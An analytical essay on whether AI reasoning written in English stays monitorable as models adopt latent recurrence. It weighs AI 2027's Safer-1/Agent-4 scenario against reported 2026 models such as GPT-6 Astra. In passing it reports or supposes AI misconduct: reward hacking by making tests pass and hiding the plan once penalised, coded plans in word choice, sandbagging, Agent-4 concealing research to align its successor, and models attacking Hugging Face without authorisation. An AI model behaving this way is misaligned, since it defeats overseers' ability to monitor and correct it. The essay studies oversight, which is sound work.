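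OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Mint's *Caution* reports that the company said its ability to monitor Astra had "decreased", and Xataka's *Lo más inquietante de GPT-6 Astra y Claude Fable 5.1* attributes the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol to OpenAI's safety evaluation of 3 September. This alone doesn't show that looping is responsible, because a more capable model can do more reasoning without writing it out, whatever its design. Pachocki said that monitoring might become harder for reasons other than changes in architecture. But according to Inc. Russia, an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra lists architecture among the causes of lower transparency, along with training methods and efforts to save computing power. The two accounts are compatible if architecture has contributed so far and Pachocki expects other causes to matter more.

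Kahn reports that many of the researchers who objected feared other companies would copy Astra's technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* relays a similar warning from Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, that OpenAI could greatly increase the amount of looping. OpenAI could do so, but the looped models tested so far stopped improving a few loops beyond the number used in training, so it would probably need a new training method to benefit.

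There is little evidence about other companies. Mynet also repeats a report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had discussed recurrent depth. The report reached Mynet through two other outlets and includes no claim that either company used the technique. Xataka describes a July article in which Anthropic acknowledged that Claude has important internal mechanisms that don't appear in its written reasoning. Any ordinary transformer can have such mechanisms, so this isn't evidence of latent reasoning in the sense used here. DiffusionGemma, released by Google DeepMind, passes vectors between revisions, but it isn't one of the company's flagship Gemini models.

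No leading company has said that it deploys a model with unlimited latent reasoning, but these companies may have unreleased models that the public knows nothing about, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027.

### The forecast with six months left

AI 2027's web edition still gives April 2027 as the date by which neuralese should look much more attractive. Its later notes revise the timelines for other milestones, but none changes the forecast for neuralese. A note from July 2025, for instance, pushes the median date for a superhuman coder back by a year and a half.

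The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, compared the scenario's predictions with events up to the end of 2025 and found that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the forecast pace. The scenario came out in April 2025 and predicted neuralese about 24 months later. At 65% of the pace, neuralese would take 37 months and arrive in about May 2028. This adjustment is crude, because the comparison didn't cover neuralese and a single technical advance need not follow the general trend.

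Astral Codex Ten's post on Astra, the most relevant later statement from one of the scenario's writers, says that letting a model loop without limit until it solved a problem would work if developers could train a model to do it, but that they currently can't. On the public evidence, post-training has grown as Kokotajlo and colleagues expected, but the better techniques exist only in small models. April 2027 looks early for neuralese like Agent-3's, although a company could be further ahead than its publications suggest.

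AI 2027 also says that the first systems to automate AI research may still think in mostly faithful English. OpenAI's statements about Astra support the prediction that they will think in English, since a model of such limited depth has to write down most of a long argument. Given the decline in monitoring, the statements give less support to the prediction that this English will be faithful.

Forecasters were divided even before Astra. When Arike wrote his post in 2025, a prediction market set up by the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger gave a 47% chance that early transformative AI systems would primarily use text. Roger's definition of text-based reasoning allows up to 100,000 major operations between readable tokens, ten times Arike's limit, so a model like the one Pachocki describes would count as using text. Another market gave a 91% chance that transformers would still be the best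 language models by 2026. That forecast is weak evidence about neuralese, because a model that loops, or even feeds its own vectors back as input, can still be a transformer.

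## What it costs to keep written reasoning readable

Safer-1's transparency requires its developer to give up recurrence and vector memory, and to keep the English it thinks in understandable and honest. A company has to meet the second requirement even if latent reasoning never works, because a model that reasons only in text can still write things that nobody can follow, or that have little to do with how it reached its answer.

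OpenBrain's method of having the model think in English, without rewarding it for nice-looking thoughts, is only a start. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect people to have developed, or at least explored, stronger techniques by 2027, but they don't estimate how much those techniques would slow a model down.

### Legible, faithful and necessary text

A chain of thought is legible if a person can follow it, and faithful if it accurately describes what led to the answer. The answer depends on the chain of thought if changing or removing the text would change the answer. A chain of thought can have any of these properties without the others.

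| What the model writes | Legible | Faithful | Answer depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neat derivation of an answer that it copied from a hint | Yes | No | No |
| Correct working in a private shorthand | No | Yes | Yes |
| A true account of a sum that it had already finished in one forward pass | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ordinary English in which the choice of synonyms carries a coded plan | Yes | No | Yes |

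Whether a model depends on its written reasoning matters because a model that doesn't can write anything there without losing accuracy. When later steps use an intermediate result from the text, the model can't easily write a false one and still get the right answer.

OpenAI's researchers use a broader term, monitorability, for how well a supervisor can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) adopt this definition in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* A chain of thought can be monitorable without being complete. If a model writes that it plans to cheat on a test, a supervisor can identify the plan, however much else the model leaves out.

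### The cost of sticking to one language

The Chinese company DeepSeek measured a loss of capability from making reasoning more readable when it built R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. An earlier version, R1-Zero, was trained with reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers, and it often mixed languages in its chains of thought. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. If that language was English, a 1,000-word chain with 930 English words would receive a reward of 0.93.

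DeepSeek reported that rewarding its model for consistent language slightly lowered performance, but kept the reward because people found the result easier to read. In a later test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered programming scores. Without it, the model's language became less consistent as training went on.

This is encouraging for Safer-1, but it accounts for the capability lost to only one part of legibility. A model can earn the full reward while using English words in private senses, as OpenAI's o3 did with some familiar terms. The loss could also grow with more reinforcement learning, because longer training gives a model more chances to find a notation that works better than English.

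The reward trains the thoughts, which seems to conflict with OpenBrain's rule. But if it only counts English words, it gives the model no incentive to hide a plan, unlike a reward for thoughts that sound agreeable.

### Rewording and cutting the text

OpenBrain's paraphrasers address the last case in the table. If a model uses only the meaning of its words, rewording its reasoning should not change its accuracy.

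Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), which AI 2027 links to. They gave a large language model eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A second model reworded the beginning of its reasoning, and the first model continued from the new wording. On nearly every set, accuracy hardly changed. But the model had not gone through the long reinforcement learning that companies now use, so it had little opportunity to develop a code, and paraphrasing might reduce Safer-1's performance more.

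Paraphrasing also takes time, because the model has to wait for each reworded passage before it continues. If the paraphraser is as large as the model and rewords everything, the system writes twice as many tokens. The model has to rebuild its attention cache from the new wording, so it loses any intermediate results that were in the old cache but not in the text. It therefore relies more on the written text, which is good for transparency but could make it less capable.

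Lanham and colleagues also cut the reasoning short at different points and asked for an answer immediately. This changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra word problems. The science answers hardly depended on the written reasoning.

Every token costs money, so companies have a reason to shorten a model's reasoning. Some shortening is harmless, such as writing equations instead of sentences in Fan and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. But compression can also make reasoning harder to monitor, as it did for one model described in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026).

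### Keeping the thoughts away from the graders

OpenAI published an experiment in March 2025 that shows why OpenBrain doesn't train its models' thoughts to look nice. During reinforcement learning on programming tasks, a model learned to cheat, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem, and it often wrote down its plan to cheat. When OpenAI penalised such thoughts, the model learned to leave them out and continued to cheat.

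A company can reduce this pressure by hiding the chain of thought from the automated graders that set rewards. OpenAI did so in the reinforcement-learning stage of deliberative alignment, where the grader judged the model's answer without seeing its reasoning. AI 2027 also links to a 2024 proposal by Kokotajlo and Abram Demski that goes further. One model does the reasoning, and a second reads it and writes the final answer. The graders see only the answer, and a paraphraser rewords the reasoning before the second model reads it. Because the models are separate, habits the second learns from writing pleasant answers should not spread to the first model's private reasoning.

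A company that hides a model's reasoning from graders gives up feedback on that reasoning. Suppose a model makes two mistakes that cancel out and reaches the right answer to a mathematics problem. A grader that sees only the answer gives full marks, while one that reads the working could correct both mistakes. The loss is hard to measure because it depends on how well the company could have used the feedback.

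Bakker and Anwar propose a way to train for monitorability without a monitor. They add a stage of post-training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

information in the text = *H*(output) − *H*(output, given the text),

where *H* is entropy. Suppose a model agrees to a certain risky request half the time. Before anyone reads its reasoning, the uncertainty about what it will do is 1 bit. If the reasoning lets a reader predict the outcome with 95% confidence, 0.29 bits of uncertainty remain, so the text carries 0.71 bits of information. A cover story that fits either outcome equally well carries none.

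The method improved monitorability in models whose reasoning had become less monitorable through compression, training against a monitor, or further training on synthetic documents. In models whose reasoning had not been degraded, it made unsafe responses easier to predict and the written reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

High mutual information doesn't guarantee legibility, though, because a private code that reveals the answer perfectly is just as informative, in this sense, as plain English. A company using a method based on mutual information would probably still need something like DeepSeek's language reward or a paraphraser, and would have to accept the drawbacks of both the method and the addition.

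### A smaller model that thinks for longer

A company could also get more of the reasoning in writing by using a smaller model and letting it write more. According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a relatively small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power to get the same result, which is an example of what Schulz calls a monitorability tax.

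An invented example shows how to calculate the tax. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it writes.

| | Parameters | Tokens per problem | Operations per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, short reasoning | 300 billion | 2,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Small model, long reasoning | 100 billion | 12,000 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ |

If both models solve the problem equally often, the readable option uses twice as much computing power per answer. The small model would also take twice as long if it wrote each token three times as fast as the large one. Both differences would disappear if the small model needed only 6,000 tokens, so they depend on how much extra writing it takes to make up for a smaller network. The readable option also loses capability on problems that the small model can't solve at any length.

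Someone or something must also read the text. An Astral Codex Ten post points out that thousands of AI systems could write millions of pages, so a company would have to use other AI systems to read them, and those systems make mistakes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring all external use in which the model has access to tools, at "significant compute cost". A monitor with a tenth of the model's parameters that read every token once would add roughly 10% to the computation. It could add little delay, since models read much faster than they write.

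Keeping written reasoning readable can be worthwhile despite the drawbacks. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without authorisation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could reconstruct what had happened.

### Better models write less of their reasoning down

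OpenAI calls the drop in Astra's monitorability "substantial" in the model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In its safety overview, OpenAI says preserving monitorability is a core goal of its research, but concludes that it also needs ways to check a model's alignment without relying on the chain of thought.

In their November 2026 study, Pachocki and colleagues looked for causes by measuring how well a model can solve problems without writing anything and how well it can control what it writes in its chain of thought. Both should affect monitorability. Better pretraining and some architecture changes made models better at reasoning without text, while reinforcement learning and training on data written by other models could increase their control over the chain of thought. The researchers expect chains of thought to become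 harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

Both measures are indirect, and a model that can control its reasoning won't necessarily use that ability to deceive. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitoring. The effects of reinforcement learning may also depend on the kind of training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examines cases in which reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes reasoning easier to monitor, although nobody trained for that.

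The finding about pretraining is more troubling for a company like OpenBrain, because training a model to predict text better is one of the main ways to improve it. If this training also lets the model do more reasoning without writing it down, leaving out recurrence won't keep the reasoning in writing indefinitely.

Pachocki has proposed a limit on this kind of progress. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), he wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On test data from OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while recent models are below 0.8. Developers would agree not to go below a certain level until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

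Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity, so a company at such a limit could still improve its model by having it write more or better reasoning. He also accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies because they use different training and test data.

Safer-1's use of Agent-2's older pretraining resembles this approach. If OpenAI's findings apply, Safer-1 would have to do more of its reasoning in text. The older pretraining would also make it less capable. That loss would be a tradeoff for transparency, but it would come from the pretraining rather than from reasoning in English instead of vectors.

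In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had already warned that the opportunity to monitor reasoning might be fragile and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. But a company that accepts slower progress to preserve monitorability may fall behind competitors that don't. Kahn writes that after the reports about Astra's architecture, Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide monitorability standard with detailed technical specifications. If every company had to meet the same standard, preserving monitorability would still slow them all down, but it would put each company at less of a competitive disadvantage.

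### Is the text the real reasoning?

Keeping written reasoning readable would be less worthwhile if a model's real reasoning happened somewhere other than its text. Wang (2026) argues in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that researchers should assume this by default. Wang considers three explanations for why models do better when they write out their reasoning: the words themselves cause the improvement, writing them merely gives the model more time to compute, or the important reasoning happens in the model's hidden states and the text shows only part of it.

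Wang finds the most support for hidden states, and relies on three kinds of experiment:

- Probes have recovered a correct picture of the situation from a model's hidden states even when its written output was biased or manipulated.
- In reasoning models, hidden states can indicate whether an answer will be right before the model has finished writing the relevant reasoning. Researchers have used this to stop models early with little or no loss of accuracy.
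- Adjusting a small number of internal features has improved reasoning without any written steps, and in larger models the gain has come close to that from chain of thought.

These experiments show that hidden states matter and that models often write more than they need to, but not that long chains of thought are unnecessary. Wang also cites Coconut's advantage on problems where searching several paths helps, but most of that advantage came from its staged training.

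Wang presents the conclusion as a working hypothesis, since most studies change the text, the hidden states and the amount of computation at once. To show that the words matter, an experiment would have to keep the computation fixed and change one written step. If the answer changed to match the edit, and meaningless text of the same length didn't have the same effect, the model must have used the meaning of that step.

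An ordinary transformer needs tokens to carry results back to its early layers, so it has to do some of the useful work on a long problem in text. This is true even if Wang is right, because Wang uses "latent" for everything that happens in a model's hidden states, including the ordinary work of a single forward pass.

The Astral Codex Ten post gives the example of a harmful plan that takes 1,000 layers of processing. A model with 100 layers would have to record its progress in text about ten times. Within each of the ten stretches, all the processing could happen in hidden states, as Wang argues, while the text carried results from one stretch to the next. Doubling the number of layers, by adding new ones or looping existing ones, would halve the number of stretches and give a supervisor fewer chances to notice the plan.

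How well written reasoning works as a safeguard therefore depends on how much reasoning the harmful behaviour needs. Planning a long sabotage project probably takes many dependent steps, but a decision to deliberately underperform on a test might fit into one forward pass. Wang cites evidence that monitoring works better when the harmful behaviour needs complex step-by-step work. Even then, a model might write down only the results it needs, not why it wants them. An attacker and a defender, for example, would write much the same list of security weaknesses.

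### Reading the vectors instead

If people could read a model's vectors as easily as its text, a company wouldn't have to choose between capability and transparency. It could keep latent recurrence and stop working to make the English legible. The scenario comes close to this when OpenBrain's researchers question the isolated copies of Agent-4 and find that it has mostly solved mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what a network's internal computations mean. The solution is complicated but not completely beyond human understanding, and Agent-4 had hidden it so that it could align the next AI system to itself.

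Current methods can detect some of what is in a model's vectors, and the probes that Wang describes could catch cases where the text is false. But a probe usually has to target something specific, such as deception, while a person reading a chain of thought may come across a plan that nobody thought to look for.

Another problem is that the lie detectors in AI 2027 raise so many false alarms that companies have ignored the results. Suppose one in 10,000 thoughts is deceptive, and a detector catches 99% of deceptive thoughts but also flags 1% of honest ones. Out of a million thoughts, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 9,999, so about 1% of its alarms would be real. A chain of thought would help investigators decide which alarms to take seriously by letting them read what the model was doing at the time.

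Readable text also helps researchers build these tools. To train a probe for deception, they need examples labeled as deceptive or not, and reading the model's written reasoning is one way to label them. Bakker and Anwar's training made unsafe responses easier to predict from both the text and probes, so work on readable text may improve the tools that could eventually replace it. A company that switched to latent reasoning before those tools were reliable would lose one of its best ways of checking them.

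## From benchmark gaps to 70x and 20x

Experiments on latent reasoning measure accuracy and thinking time, while AI 2027 compares Safer-1 and Agent-4 by how much each speeds up AI research. Relating these results requires converting savings in thinking time into research speed and separating the effect of latent reasoning from the effects of other differences between the two models.

### About three months of progress

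At 70x, one calendar month produces 70 ÷ 12 = 5.8 years of ordinary progress in algorithms, compared with 1.7 years at 20x. But multipliers rise so quickly in the scenario that Safer-1, at 20x, is only about three months behind Agent-4. OpenBrain is at 10x in June 2027 and 25x in August. If the multiplier grows at a steady percentage rate in between, it passes 20x around the end of July. Agent-4 reaches 70x by the end of October.

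*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, allows a second estimate. It lists milestones and estimates how long human researchers would take to get from each one to the next without help from AI.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Unaided research needed to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: as good as the best human coder, but faster and cheaper | 5x | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
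| Superhuman AI researcher: the same for all AI research | 25x | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than any human researcher | 250x | 95 years |

On a logarithmic scale, Safer-1's 20x is 86% of the way from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher, and Agent-4's 70x is 45% of the way from a superhuman researcher to a superintelligent one. The first full step takes 4 years of unaided research and the second takes 19, so the distance between the two models is 0.14 × 4 + 0.45 × 19, or about nine years. At an average speedup of about 38x, OpenBrain would cover it in just under three months.

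The two estimates agree, but they aren't independent, because the scenario's multipliers come from the same forecast. The 19-year figure is also extremely uncertain, with an 80% range of 2.3 to 380 years. Across that range, Safer-1 could be anywhere from less than three weeks to more than four years behind.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the group now expects AI to speed up research less before that point.

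### What else separates the two models

The loss of neuralese is only one of the differences that could affect the gap.

| How Safer-1 differs from Agent-4 | Likely effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| It has had about a month of development and is still improving | Widens it |
| It starts from Agent-2's older pretraining | Widens it |
| Paraphrasers reword its text, and separate copies plan, explain and carry out large tasks | Widens it |
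| Agent-4 helped to train it | Narrows it, unless Agent-4 deliberately did the work badly |
| It has no neuralese recurrence or vector memory | Widens it by an unknown amount |

A month is not unusually short for the training run itself, since Kokotajlo and colleagues say that Agent-4 took about three weeks to train on a large part of OpenBrain's computing cluster. But Agent-4's architecture had already shown promise at smaller scales, whereas OpenBrain had little time to work out how best to train a model of this strength to think in English.

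Models in the scenario also improve substantially while keeping the same kind of reasoning. Agent-3 uses neuralese throughout and goes from 4x in March to 25x in August, a sixfold gain. More and better training then takes Agent-4 to 70x. A difference in training alone could therefore account for a 3.5-fold gap.

The move from Agent-2 to Agent-3 is the scenario's other comparison between models with and without neuralese. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 3x in January to 4x in March, a factor of only 1.33, even though Agent-3 also benefits from a new training method. This small increase probably understates how much more capable Agent-3 is. At that stage, progress depends heavily on human judgement and computing power for experiments, so a much better coder adds little to the multiplier.

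### Turning saved thinking time into research speed

A model that thinks several times faster doesn't speed up research by the same factor. In March 2027, OpenBrain's copies of Agent-3 are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but they speed up algorithmic progress only fourfold, because experiments still take time to run and coding labour has diminishing returns.

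Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the value of faster workers and of additional workers separately. For faster workers, they asked researchers how fast they would work with a tenth of the computing power, and the median answer from six AI safety researchers was 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for leading AI companies, whose research needs more computing power. If everyone worked 30 times faster on the same cluster, each person would have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. The two estimated that this would cut progress to 22% of what it would otherwise be, for an overall speedup of about 7 (30 × 0.22). They guessed that employing 30 times as many workers would add only another factor of 3.

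These estimates can be expressed as a simple rule:

research speed = (research labour)^β

The exponent β is 1 if doubling the labour doubles the speed of research, and smaller if returns diminish. Getting 7x from workers who are 30 times faster implies a β of 0.57, while getting 3x from 30 times as many workers implies 0.32. For Agent-3's coders, roughly 900 times the coding labour gives 4x the progress, which implies an even lower β of 0.2. The 900 comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition of a superhuman coder, which provides 30 times as many workers as the company has researchers, at 30 times the speed of its top coder.

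A β of 0.5 lies between these values and is convenient for illustration, because research speed then grows with the square root of labour. A 3.5-fold gap in research speed would require about a 12-fold gap in labour (3.5² ≈ 12). If latent reasoning cut thinking time sevenfold, research would go about 2.6 times faster (√7 ≈ 2.6).

| β | Labour gap behind a 3.5-fold gap in speed | Research speedup if thinking takes 7 times less time | Research speedup if thinking takes 2.5 times less time |
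|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (Agent-3's coders) | 525-fold | 1.5x | 1.2x |
| 0.32 (more workers) | 50-fold | 1.9x | 1.3x |
| 0.5 (illustration) | 12-fold | 2.6x | 1.6x |
| 0.57 (faster workers) | 9-fold | 3.0x | 1.7x |

Both savings come from the LOTUS experiments. The smaller one comes from the comparison with a text model that wrote equations. It is the fairer figure, and it gives a research speedup of 1.2x to 1.7x. Even the sevenfold saving gives a speedup of less than 3.5x with all of these exponents.

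The table assumes that a saving on grade-school arithmetic would also hold for AI research and in a busy data centre. It also assumes that both models reach equally good answers and that thinking takes up all of an agent's working time. The last assumption is clearly too generous. If an agent spends half its time waiting for programs and experiments, thinking 2.5 times faster makes it only 1.4 times faster overall. With a β of 0.5, research would go 1.2 times faster.

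A company could also offset some of the penalty by running more copies of its model. In June, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run Agent-3. If thinking in English made each copy 2.5 times slower, research would slow by a factor of 1.7. Running 2.5 times as many copies would speed it up by a factor of 1.3, leaving a net slowdown of about 1.3x. Running the model would then take 15% of OpenBrain's computing power, and the extra 9% would have to come from training, experiments or other uses.

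### One real measurement

A recent investigation at Anthropic gives these multipliers some support. METR worked with the company's internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that share very uncertain too.

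AI 2027's multiplier covers only algorithms, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If computing power still contributes half of ordinary progress, as the scenario assumes, METR's central estimates imply an algorithmic multiplier of about 2.6x. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches 3x in January 2027. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts the real acceleration several months ahead of the scenario. By either estimate, the real acceleration is far below 20x and 70x.

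The investigation is also consistent with steeply diminishing returns. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, while the company was moving about twice as fast. Taken literally, these figures would give a β of about 0.28. But METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae also reports that, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't properly check the main estimate.

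### If latent reasoning improves judgement

So far, the conversion includes only the time saved by doing the same thinking faster. Latent reasoning might also lead to better decisions, which would matter more as experiments became the bottleneck. Critics of fast-takeoff forecasts often cite Amdahl's law, which implies that if a tenth of research work can't be sped up, research can go at most ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that a model with better judgement can make more progress with the same number of slow experiments by choosing better ones.

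The forecasters asked eight current and former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster their company would progress if everyone were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. Better choice of experiments alone accounted for a factor of 3.25, which is close to the 3.5-fold gap between Agent-4 and Safer-1. If neuralese improved a model's judgement as much as the step from a median researcher to the best one, it could produce nearly the whole gap without saving any time. The survey was tiny and the respondents were friends of the forecasters, so the match may be a coincidence.

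An efficiency factor also can't represent a capability that a weaker system would never reach. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example of Magnus Carlsen, who would not become as good as the best chess programs even if he studied for billions of years. Neuralese might similarly let a model make discoveries that a text model would never make. The theoretical results on chain of thought give reason to doubt such an absolute limit, because a text model with enough steps can carry out very complicated computations. But it might need far too many steps, or training might never teach it to find the right ones.

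The published experiments on latent reasoning can't settle this, because they mostly use problems with a single right answer. METR has begun to test judgement more directly in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Researchers could give such tasks to a latent model and a text model with otherwise identical training. They would need to include some easier tasks, because they couldn't compare the models if both scored zero.

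### A negligible penalty or a short delay

If the penalty for reasoning in English is negligible, nearly all of Safer-1's deficit comes from its rushed development and older pretraining. The accuracy results are compatible with this, since latent models have not clearly beaten well-trained text models on hard problems. A readable model can also use a limited number of loops, which would give it some of the benefit of recurrence. This position is weakest on speed, because even a 1.2x advantage lets a company do six weeks of research in five, and AI companies compete hard enough to want that.

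AI 2027 describes a moderate and temporary penalty for thinking in English. OpenBrain's multiplier grows 3.5-fold between the end of July and the end of October, and at that rate the 1.2x to 1.7x penalty from the table amounts to a delay of two to six weeks. The delay would be much longer if research were accelerating more slowly. The multiplier takes about a year to double from 1.5x in early 2026 to 3x in January 2027, and at that rate a 1.6x penalty would mean a delay of about eight months.

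By January 2028, Safer-2 is as capable as Agent-4 was in October, but it also benefits from computing power that OpenBrain buys from its rivals in November. Without that extra computing power, a readable model might have needed more than three months to catch up.

Safer-2 also doesn't catch up with what OpenBrain could have built by then with neuralese. In the ending where OpenBrain doesn't slow down, it has a superintelligent AI researcher in November and general superintelligence in December, which Kokotajlo and Lifland associate with multipliers of 250x and 2,000x. The latter would be about 29 times Safer-2's roughly 70x. Agent-5's new architecture may account for much of that difference, but the comparison shows that a delay of a few months can grow into a very large gap in capability. The penalty is temporary only if OpenBrain's rivals don't use those months to pull ahead.

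### The case for a prohibitive penalty

An October 2025 LessWrong post, which questions whether readable models can become superhuman coders at all, uses METR's time horizons to argue for a much larger penalty. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR defines a time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed with a given reliability. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours is expected to complete half of two-hour tasks.

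The post works backwards from a superhuman coder to the pretraining it would require:

1. A superhuman coder needs an 80% horizon of at least a month, or 160 working hours.
2. A model's 50% horizon is about five times its 80% horizon, so the coder needs a 50% horizon of 800 hours.
3. Reinforcement learning can lengthen a pretrained model's horizon at most 20-fold, so the pretrained model needs a horizon of 40 hours.
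4. Earlier models show how the horizon grows with the computing power used in pretraining.

| Pretrained model | Operations used in training | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 9 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 30 minutes |

Extending this trend to 40 hours gives a central estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁹ training operations. The post puts the practical limit at about 2 × 10²⁷ because text is scarce. But its 95% range for the required training starts at 1.8 × 10²⁷, so its estimates barely allow for a superhuman coder that thinks in text.

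The 20-fold limit on reinforcement learning is also a guess. The post estimates that a reasoning model built on GPT-4.5 would have a horizon of at most 195 minutes, or 6.5 times the original 30. It then allows for another two- or threefold improvement. It assumes little more is possible because xAI had spent about as much computing power on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for Grok 4, which reached only 110 minutes. Grok 4's result could equally mean that xAI used its computing power inefficiently. The estimate of available text also makes little allowance for synthetic data, which OpenBrain's models produce in huge quantities.

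### Testing the predicted ceilings

If the argument is right, a text model built on GPT-4.5 can't exceed 20 × 30 minutes, or 10 hours. METR's figures for 2026 are already higher. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR later estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is near the limit of what METR's tasks could reliably measure.

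This rules out 10 hours as a general ceiling for 2026 models, but not the 20-fold limit, because Opus 4.6 might have better pretraining than GPT-4.5. A 20-fold gain would take Opus 4.6 to 12 hours if its pretrained model had a horizon of 36 minutes, and to 16 hours if that horizon were 48 minutes.

The post's central estimate implies that a model from the largest pretraining run it considers practical would have a horizon of about 1.7 hours before reinforcement learning and a ceiling of about 35 hours afterwards. This ceiling is a harder test of the argument, which would fail if a text model reached 35 hours and kept improving without a larger pretraining run. Newsroom America reports that horizons had been doubling every four months and that METR's November update found continued exponential progress on some capabilities. With a four-month doubling time, a model would go from 12 hours to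 35 in about six months.

Some slowdown is still plausible. *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about 10x a year, compared with 3x before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of computing power. This is a milder form of the same concern and doesn't imply a ceiling.

Equal multiples of time also don't represent equal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get more difficult as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Several of the measurements behind the LessWrong argument fall within the easy range, so the same gains may be harder to repeat at 40 or 800 hours. A superhuman coder therefore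 looks further away, but the progress of 2026 is more impressive because it took place beyond the easy range.

Long horizons on METR's tasks don't show that a model can do a researcher's job, either. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon on such work grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. If he is right, models that reason in text could pass every ceiling on the benchmark and still be some way from superhuman research. But that wouldn't by itself show that written reasoning is the cause, since a model with latent reasoning might struggle with messy work just as much.

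The test also works only if the models reason in text, and companies don't fully disclose their architectures. There is no public evidence that Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview uses latent recurrence. GPT-6 Astra would be a poor test case because it reportedly loops its layers. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that its horizon without written reasoning is in line with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes on mathematics. The same researchers had previously expected models to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade. Astra did especially well on tasks that need many dependent steps, as one would expect if looping helped, though better pretraining could have the same effect. If Astra passed the 35-hour ceiling, it would be unclear how much its written reasoning had contributed.
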